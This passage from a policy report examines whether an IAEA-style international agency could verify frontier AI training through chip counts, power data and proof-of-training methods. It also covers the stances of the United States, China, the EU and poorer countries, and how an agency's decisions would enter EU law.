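| Common body, or a separate arms-control treaty | Military and national-security uses | Little public information | Most proposed agencies leave these uses out |

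## Could an agency verify compliance?

A common inspectorate would benefit rival states only if it could tell whether each state was keeping its commitments. The IAEA, the usual model for such an agency, checks on plutonium and uranium, which inspectors can weigh, whereas an AI agency would first have to decide what to measure.

### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, begin with a declaration. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons reports its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and updates the reports as material moves. Inspectors compare the reports with each facility's operating records and measure the material themselves, according to the IAEA's safeguards overview.

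The accounting works like a stock check. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 89 kg, the missing kilogram could be a measurement error or a sign that someone is diverting material. Someone who took 1 kg a month would have 8 kg after eight months, so the IAEA checks the balance over a whole accounting period as well as looking for sudden losses.

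The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. That amount is eight kilograms for plutonium, and for uranium it depends on the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most uranium weapons rely on. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon.

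| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from used reactor fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |

These times determine how often inspectors need to visit. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, according to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran. Between visits, it relies on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

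Accounting for declared material does not reveal a secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with only two. Inspectors can also take samples elsewhere to look for traces of undeclared work. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

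### What happens when a state breaks the rules

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and must report it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The agency can withdraw its assistance and suspend a member's rights, but only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions.

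Iran is the current test of this procedure. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which Iran did not explain. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The vote was 23 to 3, but Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action in the Council.

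Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. It contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites on 19 November. The inspectors had found good evidence of a violation, but they could not force their way in or make governments act.

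### What could AI inspectors count?

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends computing power as one of the most promising things to check. Training frontier AI takes a great deal of it. The chips take up space and use electricity, governments can restrict their sale, and inspectors can count them. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

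Chips and data centres are the closest equivalent in AI to nuclear material. With a chip register like the one Belfield proposes, inspectors could check that each chip is where its owner says it is. But the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

Training runs are closer to what governments want to control. The advisory board describes a system in which developers give notice before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power check for this notice before granting access. This works less well when a developer owns its data centres, because no outside supplier controls the chips.

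Finished models are the source of danger, but they are the hardest to inspect. According to the advisory board, methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove much to an outsider. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they may miss one if the testers ask the wrong questions. Stock checks can reveal a theft of plutonium because some of it is missing, but they do not reveal that a model has been copied, because the original is still there.

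Company records such as chip purchases, electricity bills, training logs and safety test results already exist and are cheap to collect, but the company being checked writes most of them. The IAEA has the same problem with states' declarations and deals with it by taking its own measurements. AI regulators have so far done little of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical method for checking the training compute that developers report. The Commission has since gained the power to request access to a developer's infrastructure, but its evaluators still need a reliable way to reconstruct a past training run.

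An agency would probably have to combine all four methods. It could use chip counts to identify who can train a large model, records to learn what they say they trained, and technical checks to see whether the records are consistent with the chip counts.

### How many chips does a training run need?

A compute threshold can be turned into a number of chips. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that this one achieves 40 per cent of its top speed:

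10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 operations a second

Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs:

10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 3,200 chips. A developer with half as many could do the same training in twice the time.

Undeclared data centres would be easier to find at the higher of the two thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can find most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100 chips, mainly from satellite images, if nobody has tried to hide them. A site with 10,000 of these chips draws about 10 megawatts. The run with 32,000 chips would need about 32 megawatts, so its data centre should be visible. The run with 3,200 chips would need about 3 megawatts, and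 a data centre of that size is much harder to tell from an ordinary commercial building. The 10,000-chip figure rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Sales records offer another way to look for hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, about thirty times as many as the 10^26 run needs. These chips are probably spread among many owners, but nobody can rule out a large secret cluster from sales figures alone.

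Better technology makes verifying compliance harder. The next table shows how many chips a developer would need for a 90-day training run, assuming for illustration that chips become three times as fast and that better training methods produce an equally capable model with a third of the computation.

| Assumption | To match today's 10^26 FLOP model | To match today's 10^25 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
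| Present chips and methods | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| Faster chips | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| Better training methods | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| Both | 3,600 | 360 |

Faster chips and better methods shrink the data centre equally, but only better methods can bring a training run below a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. With faster chips, the run still uses 10^26 FLOP and the developer still has to declare it, although an undeclared run would be harder to find. With better methods, the run uses only about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer can train an equally capable model without declaring it.

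An agency could lower the threshold as methods improve, but it would then have to watch many more companies and much smaller sites. Experts already disagree about the starting threshold. The four draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the lowest limit, a developer could break the rule by running about 320 chips for 90 days.

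Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips will become unworkable before the other parts of verification. Tracking new chips should remain feasible for some years because few companies can make them. Only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If states registered all new chips, an agency would mainly have to look for chips sold before the agreement began.

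### Which methods are ready?

Ansari rated 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement and found that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. The table sorts some of the main methods by how close they are to use. Those in the first group are already used for other purposes, such as billing or export control, but no AI treaty relies on them.

| Stage | Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
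|---|---|---|---|
| In use for other purposes | Site inspections | Whether the declared chips are present | Needs many inspectors and shows only the day of the visit |
| In use for other purposes | Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Misses developers' own data centres |
| In use for other purposes | Satellite images and electricity data | Where large sites are | Cannot show what the chips are computing |
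| Prototype | Software that recognises types of computing work | Whether chips are training a model | Researchers have not tested it systematically against deception |
| Prototype | Sensors on a chip's power supply | Whether a chip is doing the declared work | Early experiments only |
| Needs further engineering | Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Does not show what the chip is doing |
| Proposed | Secure meters inside chips | How much computation took place | Years of development |
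| Proposed | Proof of training | Whether a model came from the declared run | No secure and efficient version yet |
| Proposed | Recording all data entering and leaving a cluster | Whether any work went undeclared | Does not show whether the declared work was allowed |

Software can already distinguish AI training from other computing with about 95 per cent accuracy, using data such as power consumption and network traffic. But Ansari notes that the operators in that test were not trying to deceive anyone. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a more demanding experiment, which measured the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including periods when the chip was secretly training a model while it was supposed to be serving users. The experiment covered only one chip, and an agency would need a system for tens of thousands, but it included the kind of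 cheating an agency would have to detect.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, which is very little compared with the cost of the chips.

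Proof of training would let inspectors check a developer's account of how it made a model. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. If the records for 5 per cent of the intervals are false, an inspector who checks 60 intervals has about a 5 per cent chance of missing every false one (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05). This would be good evidence about the training run that the developer declared, but it could not show that there were no other runs.

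*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses that second problem. It proposes keeping evidence of everything that enters or leaves a computing cluster, so that an operator can prove it ran nothing undeclared. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the declared work complied with the agreement.

Building meters into chips would avoid some of these complications, but Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years until enough of the new chips were in use. An agency that started now might therefore have to wait until sometime between 2032 and 2034. Among experts consulted for the UN advisory board, the most optimistic expected such hardware to be produced at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it would never work between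 states.

States could also start with crude rules and relax them as verification technology improves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not adequately check. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off far more easily than they can find out what it is computing. But idle data centres would be very expensive for their owners, so governments would probably accept this rule only if they thought the danger was extreme.

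### What past security agreements achieved

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements: the IAEA, the American-Russian START treaties on nuclear arms, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology. It concludes that strong inspection powers were vital where they existed and that their absence did serious damage.

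The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff. Western governments learned how large the programme was from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. An AI agreement that relied on developers' own reports could fail in the same way. It would need to protect employees who reveal violations, which the UN advisory board recommends as one of four ways to verify compliance.

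Other agreements allow much more intrusive checks. Under the first START treaty, inspectors stayed at certain missile sites around the clock and examined every vehicle large enough to carry items the treaty limited. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a short-notice inspection of another member, and the accused state may not refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. A similar right would let an AI agency visit a suspected data centre that nobody had declared.

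Such access makes it harder to protect secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect companies' confidential information and partly because it thought violators could still hide their work. Confidentiality is an even greater concern for AI, because someone with access to a model's weights might be able to copy the whole model, whereas a nuclear inspector cannot easily take plutonium out of a plant.

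The UN advisory board suggests ways to test a model without revealing it. With "confidential computing", the developer supplies the model, the inspectors supply the test, and both sides review the code that combines them. The chip outputs only the result. The board warns that some states might be able to break this protection. For the most sensitive work, rivals could build and guard a neutral data centre together, though they would have to trust each other enough to put their models there.

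Inspectors can also lose access for reasons unrelated to the weapons they are checking. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons. The inspectorate eventually suspended some of Syria's rights, while Russia used its Security Council veto to protect the Syrian government.

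The certification schemes proposed by Belfield and by Trager and colleagues would avoid that veto, because member states would apply the trade penalties themselves. But the schemes would still need a voting rule that prevents a single member from blocking decisions. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide everything by consensus, which has allowed Russia to obstruct updates to the list of controlled goods. An AI agency with the same rule might be unable to change an outdated compute threshold.

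### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely. He considers a comprehensive ban practically impossible to verify because the most advanced work may be secret, AI has a great many users, and the technology often has both civilian and military uses. It also spreads quickly and can become part of many other systems.

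Kozyulin is right that a comprehensive ban could not be verified, because nobody could check every computer on which someone might run or adapt a model. But most proposals for an agency deal with a small number of very large training runs, and inspectors would not need to follow every user to check those. Like AI, nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, and the IAEA deals with this by checking what states do with it. Kozyulin's point about speed is harder to answer, because counting the chips that trained a dangerous model achieves very little once the model is available to download.

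*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes but have no comparable way to measure what an AI model can do. A nuclear inspector also does not have to be as capable as the plant, whereas someone testing a very capable model may not understand everything it does. An "IAEA for AI" could therefore have inspectors, a board and a headquarters but lack the knowledge that makes the IAEA useful.

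This is a strong argument against promising that an agency could certify models as safe. It has less force against a narrower commitment, such as not to train above a certain amount of compute without declaring it. Inspectors could check that with chip counts, power data and records, without understanding the model. But such a commitment is only a substitute for safety, and it becomes a worse one whenever training methods improve.

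Belfield also considers the criticism that the IAEA has failed. By June 2022 its Board had found six cases of non-compliance, according to a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP 2022). Six is a small number for an agency founded in 1957, but it includes only violations that came to light. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, but IAEA inspectors then followed up and confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Without the inspectors, other governments would have had to decide whether to believe Iran or its opponents.

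An AI agency would not need perfect detection to be useful. Ansari argues that the agency's equipment should reliably reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, but need not make it impossible. Combining several imperfect methods can also improve detection. If three independent checks each had an even chance of exposing a secret training run, the run would escape all three only one time in eight.

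The agency would also have to detect the training run early enough. A state that diverts nuclear material still needs days or months to make weapon parts, and the IAEA schedules its inspections accordingly. The run might give an AI agency 90 days' warning, but once training ends, the developer can use the model immediately and copy it to another country within hours. Annual inspections would be far too infrequent, so the agency would need to monitor the largest data centres continuously.

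## Would the major powers take part?

The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN scientific panel, so inspectors who had to monitor the world's largest data centres continuously would work mostly in those two countries. An agency without them could inspect at most the remaining tenth. Its members could still decide which models to allow on their own markets, but they would have no right to examine models that a company kept for itself.

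If only one of the United States and China joined, it would not help much, because neither is likely to open its laboratories while the other's stay closed. Without them, fifty other countries could still usefully agree on test methods and exchange incident reports, but a limit on training would achieve little if it applied only where few companies train frontier models.

The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit chemical plants in both countries, so neither government objects to international inspectors on principle. But the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, and Kratsios told the Security Council in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation, which quotes him, also lists a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents among that week's developments,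 so Washington is evidently willing to deal with Beijing directly. The two governments might decide they do not need an agency, or they might later want a neutral body to check that they keep their promises to each other.

### What China wants

China is more open than the United States to new institutions, but only to certain kinds. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. It is meant to promote cooperation, which a government could do without letting anyone inspect its developers.

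The Chinese government opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and called for developing countries to have a larger say. It wants access to the chips that American export controls deny it, so it is unlikely to accept a chip agreement like Belfield's. China would probably find it easier to join a UN body that shared technology and left each government to supervise its own companies.

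China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the New Delhi declaration in 2026, but neither obliged it to do anything that others could check, so its signatures are weak evidence that it would accept inspection. A better test will be whether the new organisation in Shanghai takes on any safety work, such as sharing reports of serious incidents.

### Britain, France, India and Japan

Britain hosted the first AI summit and has one of the most experienced testing institutes, but it has been cautious about joint commitments. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement, partly because it thought the statement contained too little about national security. It also did not join the September 2026 call for an international institution, but it signed the milder Paris Declaration in November.

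Prime Minister Burnham wants to broker a global agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a good forum for this because it includes the United States, China, India, Japan and the EU. But it works by consensus and has no staff of its own, so a G20 agreement would probably be a political promise that some other body had to carry out. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. An agreement on frontier AI would be of little use if it were adopted that way.

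France has done more to raise the subject at the highest level. It used its presidency of the Security Council to call the September meeting on frontier AI. President Emmanuel Macron told a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the "Paris Call for AI Security", according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). This appears to be the declaration of 9 November. If it is, the number of governments had doubled in two weeks. Macron also wants to make market access conditional on agreement with the declaration's principles, which is much tougher than anything in the text itself. His term ends in May 2027, so his successor would have to pursue it.

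India hosted the February 2026 summit, the first in a developing country. The summit's declaration had the support of 86 countries at launch, including the United States and China, but TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) notes that it was non-binding and made no concrete commitments. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential". India has shown that it can get both powers to support the same text, though this one required nothing of them.

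India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. India could raise the same objection to an AI agreement that let the leading countries keep their models and stopped newcomers from catching up.

Japan prefers voluntary rules agreed among many countries. It launched the Hiroshima Process, signed the Paris Declaration and joined the American-led statement on AI opportunity, but it did not join the September call. Japanese companies make machines and materials that chip factories need, so Japan's choice whether to take part matters more than the size of its AI industry suggests.

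### The EU's autumn diplomacy

The EU's leaders have pursued two routes at once. In her State of the Union address on 16 September, von der Leyen concentrated on allies. She wanted the EU to "team up" with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on testing, early warning and AI security (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was among those she greeted at the start of the speech, according to the official text (von der Leyen, 2026, *State of the Union 2026 Address*).

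She justified slowing down by noting that AI developers' own chief executives had called for it in the case of models that improve themselves. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute accused her of copying Amodei's rhetoric almost wholesale. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no red lines and no plan for what to do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. If the EU takes its position from the companies, other governments may wonder whether the agreement it offers is really the companies', and without red lines it has no clear demand to put to Washington or Beijing.

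Some members of the European Parliament think the EU should focus first on its own rules. Michael McNamara, who worked on the Omnibus, said shortly before the address that the EU "has already legislated for exactly this scenario", and Benifei called for full enforcement. LaCasse reports both remarks in *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*.

Eight days after von der Leyen's address, António Costa, who chairs the European Council of EU national leaders, argued for a universal approach at the UN General Assembly. He wanted the UN to play a "central role" in setting global standards and said that a few large companies could not be left to regulate the industry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). He also announced Partners for Multilateralism, a group the EU has formed with Australia,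 Barbados, Brazil, Canada, India and Kenya. The group deals with international cooperation in general, but it gives the EU a regular channel to India and Brazil, neither of which signed the September call at launch.

Virkkunen has pledged to keep seeking an agreement. The Commission became more hopeful in November, when Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, Brussels expects a weakened Trump to be easier to persuade. Von der Leyen also saw an opportunity in Congress, though she expected progress there to be slow.

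That hope is more realistic for American law than for a treaty. Congress could make testing compulsory, though Trump could veto the bill, and an override would take two-thirds of both chambers. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, and 67 of the 100 senators must then approve it. Trump's term runs until January 2029.

On 1 December ministers from several EU countries called for a global pact on AI safety, according to a *Politico* report summarised by the Belarusian news site Charter 97. They were reacting to new warnings from Amodei, who had proposed five measures that day, including compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and limits on using AI to build better AI. He also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days after a frontier model finishes training, to give inspectors time to examine it before anyone used it.

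Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said the EU should speak with one voice and initiate the agreement. His government had proposed in October that independent experts evaluate the work of frontier laboratories. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted Europe to take a more active part in writing international rules. Estonia's Liisa-Ly Pakosta said that AI propaganda and autonomous weapons needed a global response. Virkkunen and Poland's Dariusz Standerski talked mainly about cybersecurity, and Standerski added that Europe needed investment as well as laws.

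The ministers made these remarks to a news outlet, and a common negotiating position would require a formal decision. Even so, the remarks suggest that support within the EU is widening. Estonia was the only one of these ministers' countries that had signed the September call at launch.

### Guterres's deadline and the demands of poorer countries

More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended the Barbados summit, which the UN and the Barbadian government held in Bridgetown. At its close, Guterres asked UN members to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. He wanted them to finish it within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

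The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries that could not afford to apply it would get help. Guterres did not say that the framework needed a new agency, but someone would have to evaluate the models.

Guterres's deadline of November 2027 does not bind any government. Governments will have enough occasions to negotiate before then, at the Global Dialogue in New York, an AI summit in Geneva and the G20 under Britain's presidency. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities.

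Poorer countries made more practical demands. When asked, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". Xinhua reports that participants asked for regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. In the Bridgetown Call to Action, they urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Guterres has proposed a global fund for the same purpose.

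These demands also included safety. The UN's scientific panel found that models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and recommended that countries test them in their own languages. Testing only in English could miss this. Poorer countries would therefore contribute knowledge to an agency as well as ask it for money.

They also have a choice of partners. If the EU offers them inspections and standards while China offers computing power and training, many will prefer China's organisation or join both. At the July Dialogue, according to Guterres, 111 countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before, so few of them will be committed to either side yet.

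### One body for everyone or a coalition first

Supporters of a universal body want every UN member to join from the start. This would give its rules more legitimacy and prevent companies from escaping them by moving. In July, Guterres said that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology", according to a United Nations transcript.

If a treaty requires the consent of particular governments, the least willing of them can delay it for all the others. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, and the United States and China are among those that have not ratified it. An AI treaty that required both countries' consent could also fail to enter into force.

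A universal body would also struggle to include Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC. Taiwan is not a UN member, and China would oppose its joining a UN agency. A coalition could work with Taiwan more easily, but that would make it harder to bring China in later.

A coalition could begin with the governments that signed the September call and some signatories of the Paris Declaration. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board that might serve as the coalition's core. The members could agree on a definition of an incident, share test results and gain experience without waiting for other countries. But if the members wrote the rules alone, China and India might later refuse to adopt them simply because they had no part in writing them. The coalition would do better to publish its methods, let non-members observe, and leave the most contentious rules open until more countries have joined.

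### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty grew

Those who favour starting small often cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gained its members over several decades.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1961 | The UN General Assembly unanimously backs an Irish resolution calling for an agreement |
| August 1967 | The United States and the Soviet Union present identical drafts |
| July 1968 | The treaty opens for signature, and 62 states sign on the first day |
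| March 1970 | The treaty enters into force |
| 1975–1976 | West Germany, Italy and Japan ratify |
| 1991 | South Africa joins after dismantling its nuclear weapons |
| 1992 | China and France join |

Ireland, a small country, started the process that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, much as Finland, Norway and Barbados are trying to start one for AI. The treaty took more than eight years after the UN resolution to enter into force, so Guterres's one-year deadline is very ambitious. The treaty was still worth having even though China and France, both nuclear powers, stayed outside it for 24 years after it opened for signature.

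But the comparison fails where it matters most for a coalition, because an AI coalition would have to grow without the strongest powers. The United States and the Soviet Union, the two strongest powers at the time, wrote the treaty and belonged to it from the beginning, and its membership grew slowly from there.

The 1997 landmine treaty is a closer match. Canada and other middle powers negotiated it without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 states joined, but those three still have not. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since withdrawn because they feared Russia, which had never given up its mines. Members of an AI coalition might also leave if they came to think its rules were weakening them against a rival that had not joined.

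### What leverage would a coalition have?

Market access is the most obvious lever. The EU already requires companies to comply with its safety rules to operate there, and a coalition could apply the same condition across a much larger market. If an American developer earned €4 billion a year in profit from coalition countries, and accepting inspections cost it €1 billion in delays and staff, it would be €3 billion better off accepting than losing access.

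If the US government threatened to withhold contracts worth €5 billion from the company for letting the inspectors in, accepting inspection would leave it €2 billion worse off than abandoning the coalition's markets. The coalition can influence a company by restricting market access, but the company's own government can apply more pressure, as the June order to Anthropic showed.

A ban would also hurt the coalition. Europeans coped with the June halt because other models remained available. If the coalition excluded all the leading American developers, its businesses would have to rely on the French company Mistral, a few other local developers and downloadable Chinese models.

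The lever is weaker still against Chinese developers, since many of them publish their models for free download and would lose few sales. The EU could link AI to trade in general. Von der Leyen said in her address that China needs the European market, though she was talking about the EU's trade deficit. She also said that the EU depends on China for more than 80 per cent of many critical raw materials, so Beijing could retaliate.

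Smaller demands may work better. Mottley's two conditions, liability for damage and a right to cut off access, would put little burden on a careful developer. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, could hardly impose them alone, but fifty governments could put them in all their contracts.

Shared testing works better as an incentive to take part than as a threat. A developer that now deals with several national institutes could take one test that all the members accepted. The coalition could also test downloadable Chinese models without anyone's permission. To test closed models, it would need the developer's consent or a law like the AI Act, and in practice perhaps Washington's consent too. ENISA waited three months for access to Mythos 5. Testing after release doesn't cover the models a company is still developing.

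Chip-making equipment is the coalition's scarcest asset, because the Dutch company ASML and Japanese firms make machines that chip factories cannot easily replace. But the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, so the coalition has already used much of the leverage this equipment gives it over China, and China has responded by trying to build its own machines.

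Withholding ASML's chipmaking machines to put pressure on the United States would be close to self-defeating. American developers get most of their chips from TSMC, so the coalition would have to cut off a Taiwanese company that also supplies Europe and Japan. Existing machines would keep running, and a shortage might take years to appear unless ASML also stopped servicing them. Washington would have leverage too, because ASML makes the light source, an essential part of its machines, in California. The threat might get Europe's views heard, as AI Frontiers suggests, but it could hardly force either power to admit inspectors.

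### Signs to watch for

More signatures on non-binding statements would say little, since both powers have already signed some. The following steps would be better evidence, roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

- The General Assembly extends the Global Dialogue beyond May 2027 and gives it a mandate to negotiate, with neither Washington nor Beijing voting against.
- The G20 leaders agree in 2027 on a common definition of a serious AI incident and name a body to receive reports.
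- The United States and China publish the terms of their deal on incidents and show that they have used it, for example by warning each other about a dangerous vulnerability.
- A Chinese institute takes part in a joint test with the international network of AI safety institutes.
- Congress makes testing of frontier models compulsory, so that the United States has a national system that others could recognise.
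- Either power lets foreign experts check the chips in one of its large data centres, even as a trial.

The last step would matter more than all the others, because a government that allowed it would give up some secrecy. A trial could start with an older data centre that holds no valuable models.

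## How an agency's decisions would enter EU law

A developer selling in Europe would have to follow an international agency's decisions only once EU law required it, even if the United States and China had joined the agency. First, the EU, its member states or both would have to join. Then someone would have to turn each decision into a rule that binds companies. The EU ratified its first treaty on AI and amended the AI Act in 2026, which gives some evidence of how long each step can take.

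### Who can join for the EU

The EU can conclude treaties in its own name. Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows this when, for instance, the EU needs an agreement to achieve one of its objectives, or when an agreement is likely to affect its common rules. The resulting treaty binds the EU's institutions and all 27 member states. Article 218 sets out the procedure:

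1. The Commission asks the Council for permission to negotiate. The Council names the negotiator, usually the Commission, and can give it instructions.
2. When the text is ready, the Council decides whether to sign it.
3. The Parliament approves or rejects the text but cannot change it.
4. The Council concludes the treaty, which commits the EU to it.

The Parliament has this veto over treaties on subjects where it shares legislative power with the Council, including AI. The Council normally votes by qualified majority, so no single government could keep the EU out of an agency, but four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population could. France, Italy and Poland, which had not signed the September call at launch, together have about 36 per cent of the population and would need only one more government to join them.

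Whether the member states also join depends on what the EU has already regulated. Under Article 3(2) of the same treaty, only the EU may conclude an agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that an agreement can do this when it overlaps with EU law or when EU law already covers most of its subject. The AI Act regulates the testing of frontier models on the EU market, so very probably only the EU could conclude a treaty on the same subject. The eight EU countries that signed the September call would then need the EU's authorisation to accept binding international rules on such tests.

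Security is different because it remains the responsibility of each member state. The EU could not promise on France's behalf to let inspectors into a data centre run by the French defence ministry. A treaty covering such sites would have to be a "mixed agreement", which the EU and its member states join together and each state ratifies under its own constitution. Ratification can take many years. The EU and Canada signed a mixed trade agreement in October 2016, after the Belgian region of Wallonia had held it up, and several national ratifications were still missing in 2025. Most of that agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, and an AI treaty could also allow provisional application.

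Models that only their developer uses are a harder case. The AI Act exempts research before release, so a treaty on inspecting training runs would go well beyond existing EU law. Member states could then argue that they must join the treaty alongside the EU.

The EU may also be unable to join an AI agency. The IAEA, for example, admits only states. If the agency did the same, the member states would have to join and act together on the EU's behalf, as they do in the International Labour Organization when a subject falls under EU law.

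### The Council of Europe's convention as a precedent

The EU has gone through the whole procedure once for AI, with the Council of Europe's Framework Convention.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2022 – March 2024 | A Council of Europe committee drafts the convention |
| November 2022 | The EU's Council authorises the Commission to negotiate |
| 17 May 2024 | The Council of Europe adopts the text |
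| 26 June 2024 | The Commission proposes that the EU sign |
| 5 September 2024 | The EU signs in Vilnius |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commission proposes that the EU conclude the convention |
| 11 March 2026 | The European Parliament gives its consent |
| 21 April 2026 | The EU's Council concludes the convention |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies in Chișinău |

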